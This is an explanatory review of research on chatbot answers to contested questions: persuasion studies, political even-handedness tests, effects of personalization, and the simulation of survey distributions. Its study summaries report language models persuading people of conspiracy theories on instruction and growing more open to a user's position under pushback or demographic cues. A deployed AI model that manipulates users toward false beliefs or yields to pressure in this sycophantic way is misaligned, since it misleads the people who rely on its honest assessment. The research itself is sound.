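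About 81% of opening messages about the obscure topics asked what the topic was, rather than for the chatbot's opinion. A biased description can therefore influence people who think they have asked for facts, even if the chatbot never tells them what to conclude. The neutral chatbot also moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction on the liberal topics, so the liberal chatbot had no detectable extra effect.

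Fisher and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an old model, and told it to be biased, so their experiment shows what a slanted chatbot can do, not how much influence an ordinary one has. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to everyday use. Its 304 American participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from a Reddit debating forum, before and after reading a short AI response to each. The AI was always right about the factual claims. It supported the participant's view on the opinions half the time and opposed it the other half.

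After reading the responses, participants agreed with the AI on 80.0% of the factual claims, up from 63.3%. On the opinions, agreement rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. Random changes of mind would have left agreement on the opinions at 50%, so the responses must have had some influence. Agreement rose about as much on questions with no correct answer (15.2 points) as on questions with one (16.7 points). If that holds more widely, users won't reliably discount a chatbot's single answer to a contested question.

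Tone also mattered. Detailed responses in a neutral tone, without phrases like "undoubtedly" or "I'm not sure", changed beliefs the most. The model wrote in this tone by default. When it hedged, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misunderstood that position. Hedging a one-sided response may therefore reduce its influence partly by confusing people, and it still doesn't tell them what the other side thinks.

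### When changing someone's mind is harmful

These experiments show that one-sided answers change opinions, which is the purpose of a single answer when it gives people evidence against a false belief. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. Among 1,290 participants, whose belief averaged about 82 out of 100 beforehand, the ordinary version of the conversation reduced belief by 11.00 points, compared with 3.79 for a version without facts. Among the 906 people whose theories the researchers had classed as false or mostly false, the ordinary version reduced belief by 13.39 points.

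Chatbots can persuade people of false claims too. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four experiments with 3,996 American adults, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false, and it could convince people of either position. The fact that someone changed their mind is therefore not evidence that they heard a good argument.

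On a settled question, one can judge the change by whether it brings people closer to the truth, but that test doesn't work for the mayor's budget. The problem there seems to be that people with similar politics ended up with different budgets because of which chatbot they happened to get. Outside an experiment, the chatbot's slant would depend on its training or its developer's instructions, and it would push all its users in the same direction.

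A Democrat who gave more money to veterans after hearing good reasons to spend it on veterans and on schools would arguably have learned something without being harmed. When people have heard only one side, a better test of harm would be to show them the other side's case afterwards and measure how much of the change remains. If most of it disappeared, the first answer had persuaded people mainly by leaving things out.

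Some of the opinion change that Fisher and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found may also fade, since both studies measured it straight after people had used the AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured opinions immediately too, but it randomly assigned some people to a conversation and others to a single written message. Research on false balance could make a similar comparison using balanced and plain answers about vaccines, which would show whether the results from news articles apply to chatbots.

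Taking sides may also make a chatbot less useful on settled questions. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic policy conflicted with the consensus among economists. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the consensus view in three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot that tells users how to vote could therefore be less able to correct their mistakes about economics, though the experiment did not test whether giving political opinions makes people see a chatbot as biased.

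### A rule for choosing between two forms

A chatbot often can't be certain whether a question is settled, so it has to weigh the two errors against each other. Let p be the probability that the question is settled, F the cost of false balance and O the cost of overconfidence. Suppose for now that the right form costs nothing, and that the chatbot knows the answer if there is one. The expected costs are

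single answer: (1 − p) × O

Overton response: p × F

The single answer is better when (1 − p) × O is less than p × F. Rearranging gives

p > O / (O + F).

Suppose that F = 1 and O = 3, so overconfidence does three times as much harm as false balance. These numbers and all the others in the rest of this section are invented. The threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the chatbot should give a single answer only if it is more than 75% sure that the question is settled. At p = 0.6, the expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for a single answer and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for an Overton response, so the Overton response is better.

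If the harms are reversed, with F = 3 and O = 1, the threshold falls to 0.25. At p = 0.6, the expected harm is now 0.4 for the single answer and 1.8 for the Overton response. The chatbot has the same information about the question in both cases, but it should respond differently because the harm from each mistake has changed.

The experiments do not provide values for F and O, since there is no obvious way to compare a five-point drop in perceived scientific agreement with a five-point cut to a school budget. They do suggest that the values depend on how an answer affects what people do. False balance does more harm on vaccines, where it may affect whether children get vaccinated, than on what killed the dinosaurs, where it is unlikely to change what anyone does. Overconfidence is probably most harmful when many people ask the same contested question before a collective decision such as an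 election, because a single answer pushes them all the same way.

With a low threshold, a chatbot should sometimes answer as if a question were settled even when it thinks the question probably isn't. If F = 3 and O = 1, for example, being 30% sure is enough. This may be reasonable as advice. If a parent asks whether a home remedy is safe for a baby, wrongly warning them against it might do very little harm. But it would be dishonest to tell the parent that scientists have proved the remedy dangerous when the chatbot thinks they probably haven't.

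### Qualified answers and clarifying questions

A *qualified answer* avoids this problem. It gives the best-supported conclusion, the strength of its support, and the main reason for doubt. For the home remedy, the chatbot could advise against it and add that the evidence is limited.

In the earlier case where F = 1 and O = 3, suppose the harm of a qualified answer is 0.2 if the question is settled and 1 if it is contested. The harm is above zero for a settled question because some readers will take the qualification as a sign of serious disagreement, as Koehler's participants did with the two comments. It is well below 3 for a contested question because the reader at least learns that there is another side. The expected harm is 0.2p + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.8p.

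| Probability that the question is settled | Single answer | Overton response | Qualified answer | Best form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 | Overton response |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.52 | Qualified answer |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | Qualified answer |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.24 | Single answer |

With these penalties, the qualified answer is best when p is between about 0.56 and 0.91. Above that range, the qualification does more harm than good. This is a reason not to add a qualification to every answer, and in particular not to tell a worried parent that vaccines "probably" do not cause autism.

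A clarifying question helps when the chatbot is unsure what the user means. Someone who asks "Are vaccines a good idea?" may want to know whether a vaccine is safe for their child, which is largely settled, or whether the state should make vaccination compulsory, which is contested. Suppose the probability p that they mean the first is 0.6. The best direct reply is then a qualified answer, with an expected loss of 0.52. If asking which they mean adds a loss of 0.2 in time and annoyance, and the user's reply always makes it clear, the chatbot should ask. If the user's reply makes it clear only half the time, and the chatbot otherwise gives a qualified answer, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.46. Asking is still slightly better than answering straight away, but it would be worse if the loss from asking were 0.3.

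Asking the user does not help when the uncertainty is about the evidence. A chatbot can't learn from a parent's reply whether researchers have ruled out a link between a new vaccine and a rare side effect. It might find out by looking up recent studies, and the same calculation applies, with the burden of searching in place of the burden of asking.

For a mixed question, the chatbot should apply the rule to each part separately. In the carbon tax question, p is close to 1 for whether burning fossil fuels warms the climate and close to 0 for how much people should pay now to protect later generations. A chatbot that averaged these to 0.5 and treated the two errors as equally harmful would have no reason to prefer either form, and whichever it chose would be wrong for part of the question.

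## Tests of requests for a chosen viewpoint

When a user says which viewpoint to write from, the chatbot should give a steerable response and doesn't have to choose between a single answer and an Overton response. What makes a steerable response faithful depends on how much the user has specified. Someone who asks for a speech against a wealth tax has already chosen the conclusion, so the chatbot only has to find good reasons for it. The same is true for a novelist who wants a monologue for a character who hates taxes. Someone who asks whether to support the tax, and adds that they care most about the poor, has specified a value but not a conclusion. The chatbot has to work out which conclusion follows from that value, and it may not be the one the user expects. If the user states no values, an Overton response or a clarifying question fits better.

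### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

One persuasive essay can't show whether a model favours a side, since the essay for the other side might have been just as good. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that sends models 1,350 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair from each side of a US political dispute. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story that makes a political point, or evaluating the evidence for a position.

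Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures. *Even-handedness* is the share of pairs in which both responses were similarly helpful, with comparable depth and evidence. *Opposing perspectives* is the share of responses in which the model acknowledged the other side. *Refusals* is the share in which it declined to help.

Anthropic tested six 2025 models for even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (97%), followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 Maverick (66%). Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of responses, followed by Sonnet 4.5 (35%, which Anthropic corrected from 28%), Grok (34%) and Llama (31%). Llama refused most often, at 9%, while Grok almost never refused.

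The comparison was not entirely equal, because Anthropic ran its own models with the standing instructions they receive on claude.ai, which ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. A Claude model also graded the other Claude models and itself. GPT-5, as a second grader, agreed with it on even-handedness 92% of the time. However, most pairs were even-handed, so the two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports an agreement statistic (Cohen's kappa) of 0.55 for them, which implies that they would agree by chance about 82% of the time.

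The graders' ratings differed most for Llama. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response contained only the observation that the issue was complex and that people see it differently, while Claude graded such pairs as failures. A user who had asked for an essay would presumably also consider that response a failure.

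Newer Claude models score closer to the maximum. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic reports 98.3% for even-handedness without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that model's gains over Opus 4.8 came mainly on requests to advocate a position, such as persuasive essays. Opus 4.8 had more often written a fuller essay for one side or attached disclaimers to only one side's essay.

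The larger change is in how often models bring up the other side. On claude.ai, Opus 4.8 did so in 59.5% of responses and Opus 5 in 75.8%. Comparisons with the 2025 scores are rough, because Anthropic changed part of the grading when it released Claude Sonnet 5.

### Counterarguments in a requested essay

Anthropic treats a higher score for opposing perspectives as better, which is debatable for a persuasive essay. The published grading instructions use a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is a clear argument made confidently and completely, and 5 is a response with so much hedging that its position is hard to find. A response counts towards the score if the grader rates it as probably a 4 or 5. The forceful essay the user asked for would get a 1 and so lower the model's score.

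Suppose one user asks for an essay in favour of rent control and another asks for one against it. A model gives each user three paragraphs of argument and three of concessions. The pair is even-handed because both users got the same treatment. Both responses would probably count as acknowledging opposing perspectives. Neither is a refusal, since Anthropic tells its graders that caveats don't affect whether a response complies. The model gets full marks on all three measures even though neither user got an essay they can use.

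The score also combines advocacy tasks with analysis tasks. A response to "evaluate the evidence for rent control" should include the evidence against it. So the rise to 75.8% could mean that Opus 5 gives better analysis, worse advocacy or both. Separate scores for each type of task would show which.

One view is that a response with unrequested counterarguments fails to do the task. A student preparing for a debate, for example, knows that someone else will argue the other side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* treats one-sided coverage as bias only if the user has not asked for one side, which is consistent with the Model Spec's rule on requested viewpoints. An essay that is half concessions might also fail Anthropic's requirement that a position's supporters recognise their case.

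The opposite view focuses on the people who will read the essay, who didn't ask for one side and may not know that a chatbot wrote it. Stray argues that a chatbot manipulates people when it persuades them by leaving out key perspectives. He was writing about conversations with voters, not essays written on request, but a thousand one-sided letters to newspapers could have a similar effect. Anthropic has also trained Claude not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", which is hard to reconcile with making the best case for a position on request.

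The first view seems stronger for most essays, because readers expect opinion pieces and speeches to take a side. The essay can still address objections. An essay for rent control can raise the worry that landlords will stop building and then answer it, which makes the case more persuasive. Leaving an objection unanswered in order to sound balanced weakens the essay. If the user should know about the other side, the chatbot can offer that case in a sentence after the essay. A request for one side's argument does not justify including that side's false claims.

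### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

A larger test used Swedish politics, which has eight parties in parliament instead of two main camps. Before the election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, collected 97 proposals from online guides that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. The proposals include adopting the euro, taxing meat and lowering the age of criminal responsibility. The researchers combined the 107 issues with 77 writing tasks taken from real requests to chatbots, from tweets to policy briefs. Each combination came in three versions: a neutral one, one that called the proposal a good idea, and one that called it a bad idea. That makes

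107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717

prompts for each of six models, and 148,302 in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each response as one-sided, mostly on one side, balanced or a refusal.

| Model | Argued for the proposal when asked | Argued against it when asked | Neutral version: issues with mostly balanced texts | Neutral version: issues with mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 31 | 21 |
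| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 97.5% | 11 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 99.3% | 43 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 99.3% | 22 | 31 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 83.3% | 98.0% | 77 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.0% | 9 | 50 |

(The last two columns count issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts were of that kind.)

The models usually argued the side the user wanted and refused in only 0.9% of cases. They complied about ten percentage points more often when the user wanted criticism of a proposal than when the user wanted support. The researchers do not explain this gap. A simple political lean is unlikely to be the cause, because some of the proposals are left-leaning and others are right-leaning.

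If a user asks for the case for the euro and gets a balanced discussion, Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish test counts this as a failure to follow the request, whereas the model may get credit on Anthropic's test for including opposing perspectives. The Swedish test checks only which side a text takes, so a weak argument for the euro, or one with invented statistics, would pass. Bruinsma and colleagues had also not finished checking the AI labels against human ones.

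When the prompt was neutral and the user had not clearly chosen a side, GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, while Grok and DeepSeek often supported the proposal without mentioning any objection. The wording of the prompts may partly explain this support, and may also explain why no model mostly opposed any of the proposals in the neutral version. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most people would take as a request for one side.

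When a prompt doesn't specify a viewpoint, the same model can argue different sides of one issue. Of Grok's 77 responses to neutral prompts about a third legal gender, 12 supported the idea, 25 were balanced, 37 opposed it and three were refusals. A user who asked for only one of these texts could not tell that a slightly different task might have produced the opposite argument.

The researchers also compared the models' average positions with those of the parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically reliable. This comparison can make a balanced model look centrist. It uses a scale from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and each party's position on an issue is −2, −1, 1 or 2. A model that writes only balanced texts averages 0, so it is one or two points from every party on every issue.

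The study tested each request on its own. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma points out that chatbots also respond to a regular user's history, and says the team plans to study this next.

### Personal details and independence

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested how nine models respond when given a user profile. They invented 500 profiles with details such as age, education, employment and personality. They separately measured changes in tone, such as how much a response comforts the user or hedges, and in substance, such as whether the model accepts the user's account of a problem or gives up its own position. An AI judge compared responses to the same question with and without a profile, so a result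 of 50% means the profile made no difference.

On 250 requests for personal advice, the response with a profile was more comforting in 65.8% of comparisons and hedged more in 70.0%, but it was more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%. Responses with a profile were therefore generally warmer, but also more likely to tell users that they were looking at the problem in the wrong way.

The researchers also used 250 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose stories in which other users had blamed the person asking. The profiles again made the responses warmer but barely changed how much blame the models assigned (50.3%).

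The result was the opposite in debates, where a model first defended a claim, such as that biofuel is a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions, and the user then said they strongly disagreed. With a profile, the model was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of comparisons. In a further check on one model, neutral text in place of the profile did not change the model's openness, but demographic details alone raised the figure to 83.5%. A person's age and job are not evidence about biofuel, so the model had no good reason to become more open to the user's position.

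Kelley and Riedl conclude that the effect depends on the model's role: personal details make it more independent as an adviser but less independent as a debating partner. Their longer conversations suggest that the adviser's independence may be fragile. In one test, users had a short-term preference that conflicted with their long-term goal, such as preferring extreme workouts while wanting to avoid injury. Over ten rounds of pressure, the model increasingly favored the preference. A profile alone did not make this worse, but arguments based on the user's personal experiences did.

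More independence does not always mean better advice. Because the researchers assigned profiles at random, a model that challenged a user's framing may have blamed the problem on an unrelated personality trait. The profiles also contained no religious or political values, so the results don't show how models respond to someone who asks for advice consistent with their faith.

### Identity, opinion and agreement

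People mention who they are or what they think for many reasons. A user who writes "I'm a nurse and I think the new staffing law is a mistake. Am I right?" gives her occupation and opinion, then asks for an assessment. Agreeing because she is a nurse wouldn't answer her question. Nurses disagree about staffing laws, so one can't infer her values from her job, and her opinion may rest on a factual error that she would want to know about. Participants in the PARETO survey often approved of responses that took their side, and she might well do the same, but she could have asked for such a response by writing "help me argue against the staffing law".

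A statement of values is different because the user is telling the chatbot what should count as a reason. If the nurse adds that patient safety matters more to her than cost, the chatbot should judge the law by its effects on safety. It might then conclude that the law is better than she thinks. But her values should not change its estimate of how many patients the law would save.

### A decision about end-of-life care

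In an invented case, a woman with advanced lung disease asks a chatbot to help her decide whether to accept a ventilator if her breathing fails. Her doctors have told her that 30 out of 100 patients like her who go on a ventilator leave hospital alive. The machine would support her breathing but not cure the disease, and without it she would probably die within days. The doctors have also said that medicine can relieve her breathlessness whichever she chooses, and that they don't expect the planned dose to shorten her life.

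Suppose she writes that her faith forbids hastening death and that she wants to decide within it. The chatbot should accept this premise without asking her to defend it. She still needs to know whether declining a machine counts as hastening death, and religious traditions differ on this, as do teachers within the same tradition. A good response would explain the distinction many of them draw between ending a life and declining a burdensome treatment, ask what her own tradition holds, and suggest talking to a chaplain or religious adviser. It would not assume that a believer must accept every treatment.

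Medical facts can affect what her faith allows. If she plans to refuse the medicine for breathlessness because she thinks it would kill her, the chatbot should remind her what the doctors said about the dose. If it left her mistake uncorrected out of respect for her religion, she might refuse a medicine she could take without breaking the rule.

If she asks the same question without mentioning a faith, the chatbot should not guess one from her name or country. It could explain that some people want every chance to live longer, others put comfort or being at home first, and some try a ventilator for an agreed period and stop if they do not improve. It could then ask which of these matters most to her.

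| Part of the response | With the stated commitment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving hospital alive on a ventilator | 30 in 100 | 30 in 100 |
| What the ventilator does | Supports breathing, does not cure the disease | The same |
| Medicine for breathlessness | Available either way, not expected to shorten life | The same |
| Starting point | Her faith's rule against hastening death | Several priorities that people have |
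| Main open question | Whether declining the ventilator would break the rule | Which priority matters most to her |
| People to consult | Her doctors and a religious adviser | Her doctors and anyone she trusts |

If she had written only "I'm religious", the chatbot should ask whether she wants the advice to follow her faith, because some religious people want that for a question like this and others do not.

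Emphasis is harder to keep constant than numbers. If the chatbot told the religious user that 30 in 100 patients survive and the other user that 70 in 100 die, both statements would be true but could lead to different decisions, so both users should get both figures. Tone can vary more freely, which matches Kelley and Riedl's view that personal details should ideally change how a model communicates, not how accurate it is.

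Once she has decided, she might ask for a letter telling her brother why she does not want the ventilator. This is a request for one side, so the letter should give her reasons in terms she would use herself and need not make the case for the ventilator. It still should not say that the ventilator had no chance of working.

Developers could adapt Anthropic's paired prompts to test advice of this kind. They would send the same medical question with and without a religious commitment, list the medical claims in each response, and look for any that differ or appear in only one. The existing even-handedness score might miss such differences, because two responses can be equally detailed and well written while giving different odds of survival.

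## Comparisons of simulated answers with real survey data

A hospital estimating how many of its patients would decline a ventilator needs a distributional response, as does a researcher who wants to try out a questionnaire before paying for a survey. Both want to know how often each answer would occur in a reference population, whereas the woman deciding about a ventilator wants advice for one person.

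In the invented car-free streets example, 50% of residents want to expand the streets broadly (A), 30% want exemptions (B) and 20% want to keep current access (C). A balanced paragraph would describe all three positions, but a researcher couldn't tell from it whether 20% of residents support C or only 2%. A model that always gave the most likely answer, A, would make it look as if all residents agreed.

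An error like that can also make the real survey too small. The number of people needed to detect a given difference between two groups grows with the square of the spread in their answers. If simulated answers are half as spread out as real ones, a researcher who uses them to plan the sample size will recruit a quarter of the people needed and may well miss the difference.

### Silicon samples

Most work on simulated respondents builds on *silicon sampling*, a method Argyle, Busby and colleagues described in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote short first-person backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey. Each backstory covered details such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance. They gave each one to GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and recorded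 how likely the model was to complete the sentence with each candidate's name.

The backstories correct for the fact that the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. In symbols,

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory),

where the model supplies the first term and a representative survey supplies the second.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey |
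|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% |

The error was largest in 2020, the only one of these elections that took place after GPT-3's training text ended.

These results are less impressive given that the backstories included party and ideology. GPT-3's choice matched the real vote for 97% of strong partisans in every election, but predicting that they would all vote for their own party would have done as well. Among independents who leaned towards neither party, GPT-3 matched 53% of votes in 2020, barely better than chance. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) proposes the fairer test of whether a simulated respondent is more informative than the usual answer of people with the same demographics.

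Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than votes. They gave it a person's answers to 11 survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. The strength of the links between answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from that in the human data by 0.026 on average. They expected the simulated sample to match the real one as a whole, but did not claim that each simulated person would answer like the participant it was based on.

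### Two measures of distance

To say how close a simulation comes, researchers need a measure of the gap between two distributions. A common one is *total variation distance* (TV). For a human distribution P and a model's distribution Q,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

where the sum runs over the possible answers y. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for distributions with no answers in common.

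Suppose a model predicts 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, when the true figures are 50%, 30% and 20%. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. This means 10 in every 100 simulated residents would have to change their answers to match the true figures. A model that always gives the most popular answer, A, has a distance of ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5. That is much worse than the distance of about 0.17 for a model that gives each option a third without using any information about the city.

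Total variation treats every ten-point error alike, even if one of them wipes out an opinion altogether. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is more sensitive to that. It compares each distribution with M, the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/M(y)).

Take two wrong predictions for the same city. One is 30% A, 50% B and 20% C, which puts A and B in the wrong order. The other is 50% A, 50% B and no C. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the truth. Their Jensen-Shannon divergences are 0.036 and 0.118, so the prediction that erases the 20% who want to keep current access scores more than three times as badly. (Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence.)

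Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. If real people chose "agree", predicting "strongly agree" gets the same score as predicting "strongly disagree". For ordered scales, some researchers use the earth mover's distance, which also accounts for how far the misplaced answers have to move along the scale.

### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

A model can state percentages in one reply ("about 30% would choose B"), or it can answer once for each simulated respondent, and about 30% of those replies should then be B. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that models can state the percentages fairly well and still fail badly at matching them across repeated answers.

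In one test, GPT-4o was told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When the percentages were swapped, it answered B in all 200. The instruction therefore affected which answer the model gave, but did not make it vary its answers. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when 42 was ruled out, it gave 37 in 52%.

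Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point scale, and personas described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. For 20 of the questions and five of the personas, they asked each persona each question 50 times. All 50 answers were identical in 57 of the 100 resulting persona-question pairs, and one answer made up more than 90% of the replies in 80 of the pairs.

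On the full set of questions, pooling one answer from each of 100 personas gave an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey. Requesting the percentages in a single call gave 0.22. Matching the personas to each question's real respondents did not help (0.48).

A persona with six attributes describes thousands of people, who disagree with one another, and a model that gives the same answer every time it simulates that persona loses their disagreement. Constant answers would be realistic if the model were simulating one person, since someone who supports a park on Monday will usually support it on Tuesday.

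Simulated respondents can also change their answers too often. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tested this by asking them the same questions twice. With existing persona methods on one model, between 14.9% and 18.1% of answers moved to the other side of the scale, compared with 8.1% for real people who answered ten days apart. A researcher using such a panel would report changes of opinion that never happened. The paper's own method reduced the share to 7.4%.

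Jang and colleagues attribute much of the sampling failure to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In the OLMo-2 family of models, the average distance from the target on five sampling tasks was 0.24 before this training and 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after its first, second and third stages. In another family, extra training on text without instructions did not worsen results in this way. Argyle and colleagues got better results from GPT-3, which may be partly because it predates instruction tuning. They also used the model's probabilities instead of collecting one answer per persona.

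Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. Across five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sampling missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 tests, while listing 20 example answers in one reply came within 0.05 every time. Listing was an easy task here because the prompt supplied the target and the model had to do little more than lay it out. The Pew questions are a better test because the model had to estimate the percentages itself.

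A larger survey gave a similar result. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with a poll of about 60,000 Americans on 84 policy questions. They divided people into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which made 1,680 combinations of question and group. In 77.3% of these cases, the percentages the model stated were closer to the real answers than 20 simulated individuals were, and they took one request instead of 20. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much, while the stated percentages were slightly too spread out.

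For a population estimate, then, researchers should ask the model to state the percentages. Some simulations need individual answers, for example when simulated people go on to talk to one another. A simple solution is to have the model state the percentages and let ordinary software draw answers from them. The answers to each question will then reflect the stated percentages, but if the software draws each answer separately, the same simulated resident may want to ban cars in one answer and build more car parks in the next. Jang and colleagues instead varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from call to call, which reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36, still much worse than 0.22.

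### Stated percentages and the model's own answers

The percentages a model states for a population's answers may not match how it answers when simulating one person. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three models simulate people from different countries on questions from the World Values Survey. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer the model was most likely to give when it had to pick one. A developer who chose a model for its accurate percentages and then used it to simulate individual citizens could get quite different opinions from those the test had measured.

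Stated percentages also tend to be too even. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split), human answers averaged 0.75 across three sets of survey questions, stated percentages averaged 0.85, and the models' probabilities for their own answers averaged 0.32. This evenness can produce misleading matches. When Liu and colleagues did not specify a country, one OLMo model's stated percentages resembled opinion in Mongolia more closely than opinion in 64 of the other 65 countries and regions. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, and the match arose because Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly.

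Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions:

blend = w × (the model's answer probabilities) + (1 − w) × (its stated percentages).

They choose w so that the blend's top answer usually matches the model's. Across six models, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, while the total variation distance from human opinion rose from 0.288 to 0.338.

They call this a slight rise, but it brings no benefit to a researcher who only wants to estimate public opinion. Suppose a model correctly states 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, but gives probabilities of 10%, 85% and 5% when it has to choose. With w = 0.3, the blend is 38% A, 46.5% B and 15.5% C. Its top answer now matches the model's choice, which may help someone studying the model, but it is a worse estimate of the city's opinion because its distance from the truth has risen from 0 to 0.165.

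### Recovering minority answers

Researchers could correct a model with real survey data, but they would need a survey on each topic. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to recover minority answers from public population statistics alone. Their method always includes age and gender, and a model selects other relevant attributes for each question and country from a list that includes education, religion and ethnicity. The method combines these attributes into groups and estimates each group's size by multiplying the attributes' population shares. If 20% of adults are over 65 and 40% have degrees, it estimates that 8% are over 65 with degrees. This calculation assumes that age and education are unrelated, so the true figure is probably lower in a country where universities expanded recently.

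After removing implausible groups, the method generates a persona for each remaining group and several perspectives that persona might hold. A model answers the survey question from each perspective, and the method averages the answer probabilities within each group and then across groups.

Averaging across perspectives can recover a minority answer. Suppose a group has four perspectives. Under three of them, answer A has a probability of 90%, and B and C have 5% each. Under the fourth, C has 90%, and A and B have 5% each. The average probability of C is about 26%, compared with 5% under a typical perspective alone.

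Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this method on 28,763 combinations of question and country. The Jensen-Shannon distance between simulated and real answers was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on text from different communities. Most of the gain came on questions where no answer had more than 60% support, which made up over half of the total. On one question whose most popular answer had 30% support, the distance fell from about 0.17 to 0.02. The method also did better on the less popular answers considered separately, so it was not just spreading probability at random.

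Giving every group the same weight worked better than weighting groups by size, because the model made larger errors on larger groups. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use the method to estimate a country's opinion, since equal weighting counts a small religious minority as much as the majority. The experiments also left out the simplest alternative, which is to ask a model to state the percentages. All the methods compared took their figures from the models' answer probabilities, so the results do not show whether this long procedure works better than asking directly.

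### A broader benchmark

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas, choices between gambles, personality tests and more, with participants from over 130 countries. Their score compares a model with an even split U across the options:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)).

A perfect match scores 100 and an even split scores 0. The earlier prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% had a distance of 0.1, compared with 0.167 for an even split, so it would score 40. Always answering A would score −200. (In the benchmark, the bottom term is an average over the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people really are evenly split.)

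The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. All of them date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well do better, since scores rose with model size and, among eight models, correlated strongly with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94). Giving models more time to reason made little difference.

Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but lowered them where answers were spread almost evenly. They had the tuned models state percentages, so this method does not seem to remove the problem entirely. However, they used the untuned models' answer probabilities, so the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of how they got the answers.

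The models did best on ordinary opinion surveys. They did much worse on moral dilemmas and gambles, and on belief in conspiracy theories they were often less accurate than a guess that splits people evenly across the answers. A good result on political attitudes is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate what people do when they have to make a choice.

### Subgroup errors that cancel out

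A model can match a survey's overall results while making large errors about the groups surveyed. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model swaps two equal-sized groups' preferences between a pair of options. The total variation distance between the simulated and real overall results is zero, even though the model is wrong about both groups.

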